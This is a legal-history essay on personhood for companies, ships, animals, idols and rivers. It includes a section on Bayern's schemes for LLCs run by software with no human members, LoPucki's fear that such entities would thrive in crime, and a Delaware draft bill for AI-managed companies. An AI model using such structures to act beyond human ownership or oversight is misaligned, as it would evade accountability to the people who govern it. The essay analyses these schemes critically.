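Under the fiction theory, the company exists because the state registered it, but the theory does not settle whose acts are the company's. If the software secretly fixes prices with a competitor, a prosecutor relying on *New York Central* needs an employee or other agent whose intention can count as the company's, and there isn't one. A legislature could write a new rule of attribution. A draft bill, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would create a type of company managed by an AI agent. It would presume that the agent intended its acts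 and any consequences an ordinarily prudent human could have foreseen, and that both the agent and the company know whatever the agent has stored or can work out.

The group theory explains why the state should not seize the firm's money without a hearing, because the money is ultimately the dentist's. In 1888 the Supreme Court gave a similar reason for applying the Fourteenth Amendment to companies, calling them "merely associations of individuals united for a special purpose". The theory is less helpful for explaining the firm's actions, because the dentist takes no part in them. It also fits poorly with *Salomon*, because if a company is only its owners, they should owe its debts.

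Replacing a program poses a problem for the real entity theory, which might otherwise seem to suit software best because one program can pursue a goal more consistently than a quarrelling board. If the dentist's accountant replaces the program overnight with one that has different habits, the company keeps its name, contracts and debts, but the old program's will does not survive. A supporter of the theory can reply that boards change too. But boards seldom change all at once, and new directors normally learn the company's ways from the old ones.

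The philosopher John Dewey pointed out in 1926 that lawyers had used each theory to support opposite conclusions. The decisions support his point. They fit the fiction theory best, because it allows a company to have one ability without another. For the same reason, a judge cannot use it to decide which abilities a new kind of company should have.

### A company without members

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has proposed removing the dentist as well. His argument uses the limited liability company, or LLC, an American form whose owners are called members and whose internal rules come mostly from a private operating agreement. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, sets out four steps:

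1. A founder registers an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder adopts an operating agreement under which the LLC does whatever a particular software system determines.
3. The founder transfers the system's hardware and intellectual property to the LLC.
4. The founder leaves.

If this works, the software has no rights of its own, but it controls an LLC that can own property, make contracts and sue. The software need not be intelligent. A program that brokers storage space online would be enough, provided that it could arrange for a lawyer to respond to lawsuits. The LLC would still have to obey the law, and the state could still dissolve it.

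The main legal dispute is over the fourth step. Matt Scherer argues that an LLC without members is no longer an LLC. New York's statute, for example, defines one as an organisation of "one or more persons". Bayern answers that definitions do not override a statute's working provisions, and that several states already let people register LLCs that have no members yet. Under the uniform act that many states have adopted, an LLC dissolves after ninety days without a member, but he reads this as a default that the operating agreement can change.

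Bayern makes the stronger argument about the wording of the uniform act, but his examples from practice are less convincing. Lawyers register memberless LLCs to have one ready when a client needs it, and a judge could accept a company that is waiting for its first owner but reject one that will never have another owner. Bayern also notes, correctly, that a dissolved LLC continues to exist, sometimes for years, while someone winds up its affairs, but such a company is supposed to be paying its debts and closing down.

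Bayern has other methods if the fourth step fails. The founder could set up two LLCs, make each a member of the other, and then leave both, so that each LLC's only member is the other LLC. Or the founder could keep human members but make them powerless. Bayern imagines paying 1,000 scattered strangers a small sum each to join, requiring 990 of them to agree before anything can change, and paying 20 of them to vote no. It is hard to see how any definition of a member would prevent this.

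Scherer's broader objection is that judges would find the result absurd. Bayern thinks the issue would reach them too late, after the company had already done business. Suppose a robot's LLC buys a house for $350,000, and the neighbours find out eight months later, when it is worth $390,000. If a judge then declares the LLC invalid, it is unclear whether the seller should get the house back and keep the money, or what legal wrong the neighbours have suffered. The example shows why a judge might hesitate to undo a completed sale, but she could leave the sale alone and still order the company to wind up.

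LoPucki accepts Bayern's reading of the law and is alarmed by it. He expects companies run by software to do best in crime, because software can't be imprisoned or deterred by the threat of capture. It could also trade under a company's identity and hide behind it. States compete for registration fees and often do not know who controls the companies they register, so a strict state would only drive these companies to register elsewhere. Bayern agrees that one permissive state would be enough, since other states generally leave a company's internal affairs to the law of the place where it was formed. But he thinks the response to abuse should target the abuse itself, and points out that people already hide behind ordinary LLCs.

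The older cases strengthen LoPucki's worry. Courts pierce the veil to reach a company's owner, but a memberless company has none. The railway's shareholders complained that they were paying for their managers' crime, but their losses gave them a reason to choose better managers. A fine on a memberless company gives no owner such a reason, so whether it changes anything depends on how the software reacts to losing money. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes companies that AI systems run but humans own, and predicts that they will respond rationally to liability.

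The Delaware draft would also require an AI-run company to have exactly one member, or owner, which could not be another AI-run company. The company would dissolve if it had no member. A company of this new type therefore could not continue without an owner after its founder left, and two of them could not own each other. But the member could be an ordinary Delaware LLC, so the draft does not guarantee that a human owns the company, directly or through other companies. Spotlight Delaware (2026) reported in June that legislators would probably not take up the bill until 2027.

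Supporters of Delaware's proposed AIC describe the company as somewhat more independent than the June draft would make it. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) write in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* that the company can sue "at the agent's direction", but the draft allows only the member to start a lawsuit in the company's name.

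## Ships and other things as defendants

A ship can be sued but, unlike a company, it cannot sue. If anyone defends the case, it is usually the owner, who comes forward to claim the ship.

A ship named as a defendant is an "offending thing", an object or animal that the law treats as the wrongdoer so that a court can seize, sell or destroy it. The owner bears the loss, even if they did nothing wrong.

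### How a court arrests and sells a ship

*Admiralty Jurisdiction (Part 2)* (1980), an article on English and Australian law, describes the procedure. In outline:

1. The claimant starts a case against the ship and asks the court for a warrant to arrest it.
2. A court officer called the marshal serves the warrant on the ship. In nineteenth-century England he held the document to the mainmast, nailed a copy in its place and chalked an anchor where people would see it.
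3. The ship stays in custody unless the owner gives security, such as a bond, which then takes the ship's place in the case.
4. If the court finds the ship liable and nobody pays, it sells the ship, and the buyer takes it free of all earlier claims.

Arresting a ship did not in itself entitle anyone to sell it, so English claimants used to allege that the ship was perishable. The court would then order a sale and hold the money.

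Most owners prefer to give security and keep the ship working. In April 1808 a court in Norfolk, Virginia, released the schooner *Little Charles*, accused of breaking an American embargo on foreign trade, after the owner and another man signed a bond for $1,900. Ten years later a federal circuit court condemned the schooner in *United States v. The Little Charles* (1818), although it no longer had the vessel. The judgment still let the government collect on the bond.

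The victim of a collision also gets a maritime lien, a claim on the ship that begins at the moment of impact and stays with the ship if the owner sells it. The *Bold Buccleugh* sank another vessel and was then sold to a buyer who knew nothing about the claim. In 1851 the Privy Council held that the victims could still take the ship from him. A lien is worth no more than the ship's sale price, which is a problem for anyone who proposes to sue an AI system in rem.

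### The voyage of the Malek Adhel

The brig *Malek Adhel* left New York on 30 June 1840 for Guaymas, on the Gulf of California, with a cannon, pistols and daggers on board. Within days its captain, Joseph Nunez, forgot to wind the chronometer, the clock that sailors used to work out longitude. According to the first mate, whose evidence the U.S. Supreme Court accepted, Nunez fired a blank at a British ship on 6 July and made its crew lend him their chronometer.

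A few days later he chased an American brig, saying he wanted to send a letter home. When it stopped, he raised a foreign flag, told his crew not to speak English and asked for lamp oil, although he had enough for a year. As the other brig sailed away, he had his gunner fire at it.

In August Nunez stopped a Portuguese vessel at night by firing a double-loaded gun, and sent armed men to fetch its captain. He charged the captain twenty dollars for the shot and ten for a keg of oil that the gun's recoil had knocked over. His men came back with the twenty dollars, a dog and a jar of sweetmeats, but one of them said he had been ashamed to ask for the other ten. About a week later the *Malek Adhel* and a British brig collided. Nunez fired five shots at the brig and offered $500 to anyone who would bring him its captain to be whipped. The mate told the British captain that he did not know where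 the *Malek Adhel* was going.

At Bahia, in Brazil, the crew refused to work until they saw the American consul. A US warship then seized the brig, and the government asked a court in Baltimore to condemn it under an 1819 statute that allowed the forfeiture of any vessel from which someone had made a "piratical aggression".

The owners, a New York firm called Peter Harmony and Co., argued that Nunez was close to madness and had wanted clocks rather than plunder. They said that if he was a pirate, he had robbed them first by taking their ship for his own purposes. They also objected that forfeiture would punish them for another man's crime.

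Justice Joseph Story rejected all of this in 1844. He thought Nunez had behaved too methodically to be insane, and that an attack made out of mischief or hatred was as piratical as one made for money. The statute made no exception for innocent owners. Treating the ship as the offender was an old practice in admiralty, the law of the sea, and Story defended it as "the only adequate means of suppressing the offence or wrong", or of making sure the victims were compensated. He added that an owner who entrusts a ship to a captain implicitly accepts the risk of losing it through the captain's misconduct.

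Deterrence explains this forfeiture better than compensation does. The statute divided the proceeds between the government and the captors, so the Portuguese captain did not get his twenty dollars back. The government's lawyer had argued that Congress wanted to stop piracy by taking away the means of committing it. Owners who may lose their ships also have a reason to choose captains carefully.

The same firm owned the cargo, and the court returned it. The statute mentioned only the vessel, and Story would not extend a penalty beyond the statute's wording. International law normally spared cargo unless its owner had taken part in the offence, and Story stressed that these owners were "confessedly innocent". They were equally innocent with regard to the ship, which they still lost, so their degree of blame cannot justify treating the two differently. The difference makes sense if the aim was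 to take away the armed vessel that Nunez had used.

### A ship that speaks through its captain

Story relied on Chief Justice John Marshall's opinion in the case of the *Little Charles*. The schooner had left North Carolina in January 1808, supposedly taking corn to Charleston, and arrived in Virginia with West Indian goods. Its captain swore in his customs report that he had loaded them in Antigua. The report proved the offence, but the trial judge refused to consider it because the captain was not a party to the case.

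Marshall, then sitting as a circuit judge, disagreed. He accepted that "inanimate matter can commit no offence," but reasoned that the crew put the ship in action under the captain's direction, so "[t]he vessel acts and speaks by the master." This rule attributes the captain's acts and words to the ship, much as other rules count a manager's acts as a company's. Marshall also had a more ordinary reason that would have been enough to admit the report: the owner had chosen the captain, and reporting the ship's arrival was part of the captain's job.

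In *The Palmyra* (1827), the Supreme Court had to decide whether the government could take a ship without first convicting anyone. The US Navy had captured the *Palmyra*, a Spanish privateer (a private vessel licensed to attack enemy shipping), after its crew plundered two merchant vessels. The owners' lawyer pointed out that at common law a felon's goods went to the Crown only after a conviction.

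Story answered that statutory forfeitures were different. The law considered the thing the offender, he wrote, "or rather the offence is attached primarily to the thing". His correction matters because an offence can be attached to a thing that has done nothing wrong. His practical reason was that Congress had provided no personal punishment for these lesser acts of piracy, so the government could never have used the statute if it had needed a conviction first.

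The justices could not agree about the facts, so a lower court's acquittal of the brig *Palmyra* stood. But they canceled the $10,288.58 in damages that the lower court had awarded the ship's owners, because the navy had good reason to be suspicious.

### The compulsory pilot

In the piracy case the owners had at least chosen the captain, but New York law required foreign ships using its port to take the first licensed pilot who offered to guide them. In July 1863 a pilot ran the British steamship *China* into an American brig, which sank. The steamship's officers had obeyed his orders, and everyone agreed that he alone was at fault.

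In *The China* (1868), the U.S. Supreme Court held a ship liable for a collision caused by its pilot. English courts would have held neither the ship nor its owners liable, because the pilot was not the owners' servant. Justice Noah Swayne wrote that a claim against the pilot "would frequently be a mere delusion", since he could seldom pay for a sunken ship, and the victims of the worst accidents would be the least likely to recover. Swayne also argued that the pilot worked for the ship's benefit, that its owner paid him, and that the captain could remove him if he was drunk or plainly incompetent. The collision had also created a maritime lien, which did not depend on whose servant the pilot was.

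In a later accident of the same kind, the French liner *La Bretagne* struck a pier in December 1892 while leaving New York under a compulsory pilot, and did more than $13,000 of damage. Admiralty courts could not then hear claims for damage on land, so the pier's owner had to sue the shipping company at common law. In *Homer Ramsdell Transportation Company v. La Compagnie Générale Transatlantique* (1901), the Supreme Court held that the company was not liable. The pilot was not its servant, because the law had required the company to take him.

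So the owner of a sunken brig could recover for a pilot's mistake and the owner of a broken pier could not, although the shipowners were equally innocent. The Supreme Court reconciled the two results by explaining that *The China* rested on the liability of the ship itself. Congress removed this difference in 1948 by letting admiralty courts hear claims for damage that ships do on land.

### Who pays after an $8 million collision

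Lawyers explain claims in rem in two main ways. On the personification theory, the ship is the real defendant and has liabilities separate from its owner's. On the procedural theory, arresting the ship is a way to make its owner come to court and pay.

Suppose a freighter worth $5 million rams a trawler and causes $8 million of damage. The table shows what the trawler's owner would get from a claim in rem under a pure version of each theory. For simplicity, it leaves out legal costs, other creditors and the statutes that often let shipowners limit their liability.

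| What happened | Personification theory | Procedural theory |
|---|---|---|
| The freighter's crew were careless, and its owner defends the case | $5 million | $8 million |
| The crew were careless, and the owner stays away | $5 million | $5 million |
| Only a compulsory pilot was careless | $5 million | Nothing |
| The crew were careless, but the owner sold the freighter before its arrest | $5 million | Nothing |

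In the first case, the procedural theory makes the defendant ship's owner personally liable for the whole loss if he appears in court. Under the personification theory, the trawler's owner would have to bring a separate claim in personam for the other $3 million. The personification theory is better for the claimant in the cases of the pilot and the sale, because the procedural theory gives the claimant nothing when the ship's owner owes nothing.

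No country follows either column exactly. English courts favour the procedural theory, yet they follow the *Bold Buccleugh* and would let the trawler's owner take the freighter from its new owner. Parliament has also made owners liable for compulsory pilots. In *The Dictator* (1892), rescuers arrested a ship to claim a £5,000 reward, and the court awarded them £7,500 and made the owners pay the extra £2,500 personally. American courts generally refuse to award more than the security, but in 1947 one awarded a ship's rescuers $45,100 on a bond of $25,000 and ordered the owner to pay the difference.

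### Why treat a ship as a defendant?

In *The Common Law* (1881), Oliver Wendell Holmes, who later decided the circus poster case, traced the practice to early law, which he argued let victims take revenge on whatever had harmed them, whether it was a man, an ox or a tree. The rule remained after the desire for revenge had faded, and later judges found new reasons for it. Cremean (2024), in *Liability In Rem without Liability In Personam*, quotes Holmes's description of a ship as "the most living of inanimate things". Holmes knew that a ship was convenient security when its owners lived abroad. He thought this had helped the practice continue, but doubted that it was the origin.

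There is a less primitive explanation in English legal history. From the seventeenth century the common-law courts tried to take business away from the Court of Admiralty. They could order it to stop hearing claims against people, but they had no similar procedure for claims against ships. In *The Indian Grace (No 2)*, Lord Steyn said that admiralty lawyers had therefore presented the ship as the defendant to protect their court's jurisdiction. The court had an obvious motive to do this, whatever its judges believed about ships. This does not rule out Holmes's explanation, since lawyers who needed a fiction may well have chosen an old one.

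The *Indian Grace* was carrying munitions from Sweden to India when fire broke out in a hold. According to Lloyd's Maritime Law Newsletter's *Republic of India v India Steamship Co Ltd*, the cargo's owners sued the shipowners in personam in India over the part that had not arrived, then brought a claim in rem in England for damage to all of it. An English statute bars a second claim between the same parties, but it would not apply if the defendant in England was the ship rather than its owners. In a judgment given in October 1997 and reported in 1998, Lord Steyn, for the House of Lords, decided that a claim in rem is really against the shipowners, so the second claim was barred.

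That sensibly spared the owners from defending the same dispute twice, but Steyn's reasoning went further than it needed to. If a claim in rem is always against the owner, it is hard to see why an innocent buyer can lose a ship over a collision that happened under a previous owner. The Australian judge James Allsop, in criticism of Steyn that Cremean calls "withering", said that a claim in rem begins as a claim against the ship, and that treating it as a claim in personam would make it "a dangerous lottery" for people trying to recover just debts.

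American critics have focused on the unfairness to owners. Burke's *Maritime Liens* quotes a 1960 opinion in which Learned Hand called the ship's separate liability a fiction from the early history of the law. Hand repeated an unnamed writer's complaint that a fiction is a poor reason for "taking one man's property to satisfy another man's wrong". The leading American textbook, by Grant Gilmore and Charles Black, calls the ship's personality a "literary theme".

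Hand had been more willing to use the fiction when he was a trial judge. Pollak (1983), in *Cavcar Company, an Iranian Corporation v. M/V Suzdal*, cites two of Hand's decisions from the early 1920s that held ships liable under contracts their owners had not made. Pollak wrote for a federal appeals court in a case about 49 Ford Broncos that the *Finn Amer* had taken from Philadelphia to Iran. The company operating the ship ordered it to leave before anyone unloaded the trucks, and it brought them back to Philadelphia, where US Customs sold them. The Finnish shipowner had not signed the bill of lading, which set out the terms of carriage. The court held the ship liable anyway, because it had ratified those terms by sailing with the trucks on board.

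Although a ship cannot agree to a contract, Davies (2000), in *In Defense of Unpopular Virtues*, gives a practical justification for holding it liable. Today one company often owns a ship while others operate it and deal with customers. A customer whose trucks never arrive may not know which company is responsible. Davies argues that holding the ship liable leaves that question to the companies best placed to settle it. The owner can choose whom to do business with and write a contract that makes the operator repay any losses. Hand's objection still applies if the operator is bankrupt, because the owner then pays for a wrong it did not commit. But someone innocent must then bear the loss, and the customer had even less control over the operator than the owner did.

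Anderson (2023), in *The Sea Corporation*, finds that shipping law more broadly served a business purpose. Merchants owned ships in shares long before most of them could form companies, and they could sell their shares, appoint managers and limit their losses. Swayne's account in *The China* supports the point about losses, since he wrote that medieval shipowners could end their liability by abandoning the ship to its creditors.

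Like a company, a shipping business had assets that its own creditors could count on, because maritime liens gave them a priority that ordinary contracts could not. If three merchants own a ship and one goes bankrupt, the sailors and anyone the ship has injured can enforce their liens against it ahead of his personal creditors. Shipping law also favours employees and accident victims over ordinary trade creditors, and Anderson thinks company law should do the same.

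Anderson says there is no evidence that the modern company descended from the ship. In his view, merchants faced similar problems on land and at sea, and the law developed similar solutions separately. His account explains why a separate pool of assets was useful even when nobody had done wrong. It explains the forfeiture of the *Malek Adhel* less well, because seizing a ship for piracy did not help the people who had lent money on it.

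### Slaves, pigs and railway engines

Holmes relied partly on Roman law. If a slave stole or damaged something, the owner could either pay the penalty or hand the slave over to the victim (noxal surrender). A similar choice applied to a son under his father's authority and, from early times, to a domestic animal that caused harm. The claim followed the wrongdoer, so if the owner sold the slave, the victim could sue the buyer, much as a collision victim can now take a ship from its new owner.

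Holmes thought that surrender came first and that payment began as a way to buy off the victim's revenge. The Roman jurist Gaius gave a different reason for the rule in his own time, the second century. He said it would be unfair for a slave's wickedness to cost the owner more than the slave's body. That limits the owner's loss to the slave's value, as in a claim against a ship. It also treats the slave, a person who could be guilty and would suffer from being surrendered, as a sum of money.

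Roman law had a separate rule for animals. The jurist Ulpian wrote that an animal cannot commit a wrong because it lacks reason, but its owner still had to pay for the harm or surrender the animal. His comment is good evidence that a legal system can make an animal answerable without considering it guilty, although it does not show what the people who made the rule some six centuries earlier believed.

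Medieval and early modern courts in parts of Europe went further and put animals on trial. Secular courts mainly dealt with pigs that had killed children, while church courts held proceedings against insects and rodents that destroyed crops. In 1457, a court at Savigny in Burgundy sentenced a sow to hang for killing a five-year-old boy. Her six piglets had blood on them, but nobody could prove that they had taken part. The court would have left them with their owner if he had vouched for their future behaviour, but he refused, so it gave them to the local noblewoman.

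The distinction between the sow and her piglets suggests that the judges were assessing guilt, but much of what people repeat about these trials comes from later retellings. Many of the original records are only hangmen's bills. A receipt from 1386 confirms the execution of a sow at Falaise in Normandy, but the famous detail that she wore human clothes comes from much later descriptions of a church painting that no longer exists. The French lawyer Barthélemy de Chasseneuz supposedly defended the rats of Autun by arguing that cats made it too dangerous for them to come to court. That story also comes from later writers, not from a record of the case.

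Philippe de Beaumanoir, a French royal official who wrote down the customs of his region in about 1283, said that executing animals was pointless because they do not know good from evil. His complaint suggests that some lords did execute animals, but it doesn't show why. They might have wanted to remove a dangerous pig, reassure a frightened village or show that they had the right to carry out executions there.

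Under the English law of deodand, from the Latin for "to be given to God", an object or animal that caused a person's death was forfeit to the Crown, in theory for charitable use. In practice a coroner's jury put a value on it and the owner usually paid that sum, often to a local lord who had acquired the right to collect it. If a man fell to his death from the wheel of a standing cart, only the wheel was forfeit, but if a moving cart ran over him, the Crown could take the whole cart and its load because their weight had made the injury worse.

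The law of ships probably did not come from deodands. A vessel could become a deodand if someone fell from it into a river and drowned, but English lawyers did not apply the rule at sea, where admiralty courts were arresting ships.

By the early nineteenth century juries often set deodands at a few shillings, but railway accidents led them to set much larger ones. On Christmas Eve 1841 a Great Western train ran into a landslip in Sonning Cutting, near Reading, killing at least eight passengers, and a jury set a deodand of £1,000. Juries in other railway cases also chose large sums when they thought a company had been careless, so they were evidently using an old rule about objects to punish companies. The companies often persuaded higher courts to cancel the large awards on technical grounds.

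None of the money had to go to the victims' families, who then had no right to sue over a death. Parliament gave them that right in 1846 and abolished deodands that year. Once a widow could sue the railway company for her own loss, there was little reason to keep charging the company for the engine.

### From pirate ships to family cars

American courts did not adopt deodands, but they kept forfeiture by statute and extended it from ships and smuggled goods to stills, cars and houses. In *Calero-Toledo v. Pearson Yacht Leasing Co.* (1974), a company had leased a $19,800 yacht to two residents of Puerto Rico. The authorities found marijuana on board and seized the yacht without warning the company, which knew nothing about the drugs. The Supreme Court upheld the seizure. Justice William Brennan described the history of deodands and cited the *Palmyra* and the *Malek Adhel*. He also gave modern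 reasons, arguing that forfeiture stops people from using the same property for another crime and that the risk of losing property encourages owners to be careful about whom they lend it to.

Brennan suggested that the Constitution might protect owners whose property had been stolen or who had done everything reasonable to prevent its misuse. In *Bennis v. Michigan* (1996), Tina Bennis tried to rely on that suggestion. Detroit police had caught her husband with a prostitute in a 1977 Pontiac that the couple had recently bought for $600. A Michigan court declared the car a public nuisance, ordered it forfeited and gave her nothing for her share. The Supreme Court upheld the order by five votes to four. Chief Justice William Rehnquist relied on a long line of cases, beginning with the *Palmyra*, that had rejected an owner's innocence as a defence.

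Congress responded to wider complaints about forfeiture with the Civil Asset Forfeiture Reform Act of 2000. Under most federal forfeiture laws, owners can now keep their property if they prove they did not know about the offence, or did all they reasonably could to stop it once they found out. People who bought the property later have a similar defence if they paid for it and had no reason to suspect anything. The Act does not cover some customs and tax seizures. It also does not bind the states, so it would not have saved the Pontiac. The piracy statute does not appear to be among the exceptions, so Peter Harmony and Co. would have had a good chance of keeping the *Malek Adhel* today.

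### Did judges think the ships were guilty?

Holmes's theory is more plausible as an account of where these rules came from than of why later judges applied them. Marshall denied that matter could commit an offence in the same passage in which he described a ship as speaking. The judges had practical reasons for their decisions and usually stated them. Swayne's first practical concern in *The China* was whether the pilot could pay damages.

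The exceptions support the same conclusion. *Admiralty Jurisdiction (Part 2)* cites American authorities suggesting that a ship is not liable for what people do with it after taking it unlawfully. If the ship itself were guilty, it should not matter whether a thief or a captain was steering. The distinction makes sense if the owner bears the risk of what people do once he has allowed them on board. It also explains why the owners of the *Malek Adhel* tried to portray Nunez as having stolen their brig. Their argument was weak because they had given him command of it.

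Some decisions have depended on whether the thing itself did the harm. In *Currie v M'Knight* (1897), a crew caught in a storm cut another vessel's mooring ropes to get their own ship out to sea, and the other vessel was wrecked. The House of Lords refused the victims a maritime lien because the crew, not their ship, had done the damage, although the crew were as responsible as if they had rammed the other vessel. But the rule has a use that does not depend on blaming the ship. A maritime lien can take priority over a lender's mortgage, and without some such limit the lender could lose its security because of anything a sailor did.

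In *Austin v. United States* (1993), the Supreme Court rejected the idea that forfeiture concerns only the thing. It held that the constitutional ban on excessive fines can apply to forfeitures because they partly punish the owner. It reasoned that even the old cases about guilty property assumed that the owner had been negligent in letting someone misuse it. That reasoning fits a shipowner who hires a violent captain, but it is harder to apply to the *Malek Adhel*, where nobody suggested that the owners should have known what Nunez was like.

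The fiction still affected results, because judges could keep applying it where the original reasons no longer held. Justice Anthony Kennedy made this point in his dissent in *Bennis*. Courts had seized ships, he wrote, because the people responsible were often half a world away and the victims needed some source of compensation. Tina Bennis lived in the Detroit area, and the money from her car would not compensate anyone.

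## Animals, temple deities and rivers as claimants

Animals, temple idols and rivers, unlike ships, usually appear in court as claimants, because someone has sued in their name for land, clean water or release from a zoo.

The law can protect a being without letting it claim anything. New York makes it a crime to torture an animal, but if prosecutors ignore a cruel owner, the dog has no case of its own. In *Should Trees Have Standing?* (1972), Christopher Stone, a law professor at the University of Southern California, explained the difference using a polluted stream. A landowner downstream could sue the factory, but if she did not mind the pollution, it continued. If she did sue, the judge counted her losses and not the harm to the fish, and she could settle on terms that let the factory carry on. Stone said that the stream would have rights of its own only if:

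- someone could sue in its name, whatever the landowner wanted
- the judge took the harm to the stream into account
- the remedy benefited the stream

A stream cannot hire a lawyer, consider a settlement or spend its damages on a clean-up, so a human must do these things for it. Giving a non-human a claim therefore also gives some person the power to manage that claim.

### The idol and its manager

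Indian courts have worked with such representatives for well over a century. Hindu rulers and merchants gave land to temples, and British-run courts later had to decide who owned it. The donor was often long dead, and the *shebait*, who managed the idol's property and worship, was not the owner. In *M Siddiq v. Mahant Suresh Das* (2019), the Supreme Court of India explained that judges had recognised the idol as a legal person to stop shebaits from mismanaging or selling the land and to protect worshippers' access to it.

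Those judges recognised the idol, as the symbol of the donor's purpose, as the legal person, rather than God. If temple land belonged to the Supreme Being, two temples disputing a field would be the same party. Mr Justice Eve, who declined to make a declaration in favour of a spirit, could perhaps have accepted an idol as a legal person on this basis. An idol can own land, sue and owe income tax, and its shebait, or manager, handles these matters for it.

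Disagreements between shebaits complicate this arrangement. In *Pramatha Nath Mullick vs Pradyumna Kumar Mullick* (1925), members of a wealthy Calcutta family took yearly turns to worship an idol that an ancestor had set up before his death in 1846. Pramatha moved the idol to his own house when his turn came in 1911, and again in 1914. Pradyumna objected in 1917, relying on an 1888 deed that forbade anyone to remove the idol from its building until the family had provided another building at least as valuable. In the lower court, a barrister had argued that the idol was ordinary family property, and admitted under questioning that on that view an earlier heir could have thrown it into the river.

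The Privy Council rejected that argument. It compared a shebait to the manager of an infant heir's estate and held that "the will of the idol in regard to location must be respected". In practice, this rule attributes to the idol whatever the shebait decides while conducting the worship properly.

The rule could not settle this dispute, because the relatives who shared the office wanted different things and each was defending his own rights. The judges sent the case back to Calcutta and said the idol should appear through "a disinterested next friend appointed by the Court". They also wanted the women of the family to join the case, because the women were entitled to worship the idol but not to manage it.

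### A temple's claim in London

In 1976 a labourer in Pathur, in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, found a buried statue of the god Shiva and sold it. The Bumper Development Corporation bought it in good faith in 1982 from a London dealer, who had supplied a false history. The police seized the statue, and the ruined temple at Pathur was one of the claimants.

In *Bumper Development Corporation Ltd v Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis* (1991), the English Court of Appeal let the temple sue. Lord Justice Purchas explained that English law gives artificial personality only to companies and similar groups of people. He saw a "formidable conceptual difficulty" in hearing a claimant that was, on one view, "little more than a pile of stones". But Indian law recognised the temple, and the judges accepted this out of comity, the respect that courts show for another country's law. The temple won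 the statue, but a similar ruin in England still could not have sued.

### The deity and the ground at Ayodhya

In December 1992 a crowd destroyed the Babri Masjid, a mosque more than 450 years old in the town of Ayodhya. Many Hindus believe the site is the birthplace of Lord Ram. Five lawsuits over the site had begun between 1950 and 1989. In the last, a next friend sued in the names of the deity, as embodied in the idols there, and of the birthplace itself.

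The Supreme Court of India accepted the deity as a legal person, which no party had disputed, but refused to accept the land as one. The court reasoned that treating the land as a person would end every rival claim to own it, purely because of what one side's worshippers believed. LiveLaw's *Why SC Held That Ram Janam Bhumi Is Not A Juristic Person?* (2019) quotes the judges' further worry that people would make the same claim for any ordinary land where, for example, a god was said to have married.

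The deity still won the site, which the government was to hand to a trust. The court also ordered five acres elsewhere in Ayodhya for a new mosque, because Muslims had been wrongly deprived of the old one. The deity's status as a separate claimant from its human supporters mattered a good deal. The Nirmohi Akhara, a Hindu order that said it was the shebait, sued in 1959 and was too late, but the deity's suit was in time even though it came thirty years later. The judges accepted that the parties to the earlier suits had been pursuing their own interests and that the deity had not been one of them.

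Critics think that faith decided the case anyway. Gupta and Prem (2022), in *Zameen Zameen Ki Ladai*, point out that the judges called everything before Britain annexed the region in 1856 legally irrelevant. But the judges then held the lack of evidence of prayers in the mosque before that date against the Muslim side, and relied on travellers' accounts of earlier Hindu worship. This is a serious objection to the findings about who had possessed the land, but a much weaker objection to allowing a deity to be a claimant, since the same evidence would have caused the same difficulty if only human worshippers had sued.

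### Valleys and rivers

Stone had rushed his article into print because of a pending case. Disney planned a $35 million ski resort at Mineral King, a valley in California's Sierra Nevada, and the Sierra Club, a conservation group, sued to stop the government from approving it. The club relied on its long-standing concern for the mountains and chose not to allege that its members used the valley. In *Sierra Club v. Morton* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court held 4–3 that concern about a problem does not count as an injury.

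Justice William Douglas dissented and cited Stone. He observed that a ship has a legal personality, "a fiction found useful for maritime purposes", and that companies also count as persons in court. He thought valleys, rivers and groves of trees should be able to sue too, with people who had a real relationship with them speaking on their behalf.

The comparison with ships is weaker than it sounds, because courts mostly treated ships as legal persons so that people could sue them, not so that ships could bring claims. Companies are a better comparison, but a company's rules identify the directors who speak for it, whereas Douglas's examples of people who could speak for a river included a fisherman, a canoeist and a logger, who might well want opposite things.

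The Sierra Club returned to court with an amended complaint about its members' use of the Mineral King valley, and Congress added the valley to a national park in 1978. American conservation groups have seldom needed Douglas's theory because they can usually find a person whose own use of a place has been harmed.

Stone answered the objection that nature cannot say what it wants by arguing that a dry lawn shows it needs water. He wrote that a guardian could be surer that smog-damaged pines want the smog to stop than directors can be that a company wants to pay a dividend. This argument is persuasive about smog, but it helps less when a guardian has to choose between parts of the same river, such as introduced trout and the native fish they eat.

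In 2017 New Zealand's parliament made the Whanganui River a legal person with rights, duties and liabilities. The Māori tribes of the Whanganui had disputed the Crown's control of the river since the nineteenth century, and the Te Awa Tupua Act carried out a settlement between them. Making the river a person let both sides stop arguing about which of them owned it. The Act covers the whole river, from the mountains to the sea, and two people speak for it, one nominated by the tribes and one by the Crown. The Act gave the river the Crown's parts of the riverbed, but it left existing private property rights alone and gave nobody ownership of the water.

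On the day that Act became law, the High Court of the Indian state of Uttarakhand declared the Ganges and the Yamuna legal persons too. It relied on the deity cases, since Hindus worship both rivers, and named three officials to act as the rivers' parents. The state government appealed, asking how its officials could act for rivers that also flow through other states, and whether they would have to compensate flood victims. India's Supreme Court stayed the order that July. The Court's remark in the Ayodhya judgment that the law had "yet to accept" immovable property as a legal person would make the order harder to revive.

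### Petitions for captive animals

Habeas corpus is a court order that makes a jailer or other captor justify holding someone. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an American campaigning group, has sought it for chimpanzees and elephants in several states. Its best-known petition was for Happy, an Asian elephant who had lived at the Bronx Zoo for 45 years. Two elephant companions had died, and the zoo kept her apart from its only other elephant because the two did not get on. The group argued that Happy should have a right to liberty because she was intelligent and autonomous. It did not allege that the zoo had broken any animal-welfare law.

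In *Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Breheny* (2022), New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, rejected the petition by five votes to two. Chief Judge Janet DiFiore wrote that the order protects humans "because they are humans", and that intelligence does not affect who qualifies. The Los Angeles Times' *Bronx Zoo elephant named Happy isn't a person, court rules* (2022) reports that the zoo's side had warned a win could lead to cases for pets and farm animals. The majority agreed, listing medical research and guide dogs among the practices at risk, and told campaigners to go to the legislature.

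The majority also objected that the group wanted to move Happy to a sanctuary rather than set her free, whereas New York courts generally grant habeas corpus only to someone entitled to immediate release. Judge Rowan Wilson's dissent weakens this point by citing an old case in which a court used habeas corpus to take a girl from her father and place her with someone else. Courts had also used it for enslaved people while the law still classed them as property. The majority called the comparison with enslaved people "odious", although Wilson had said plainly that humans should have greater rights than elephants.

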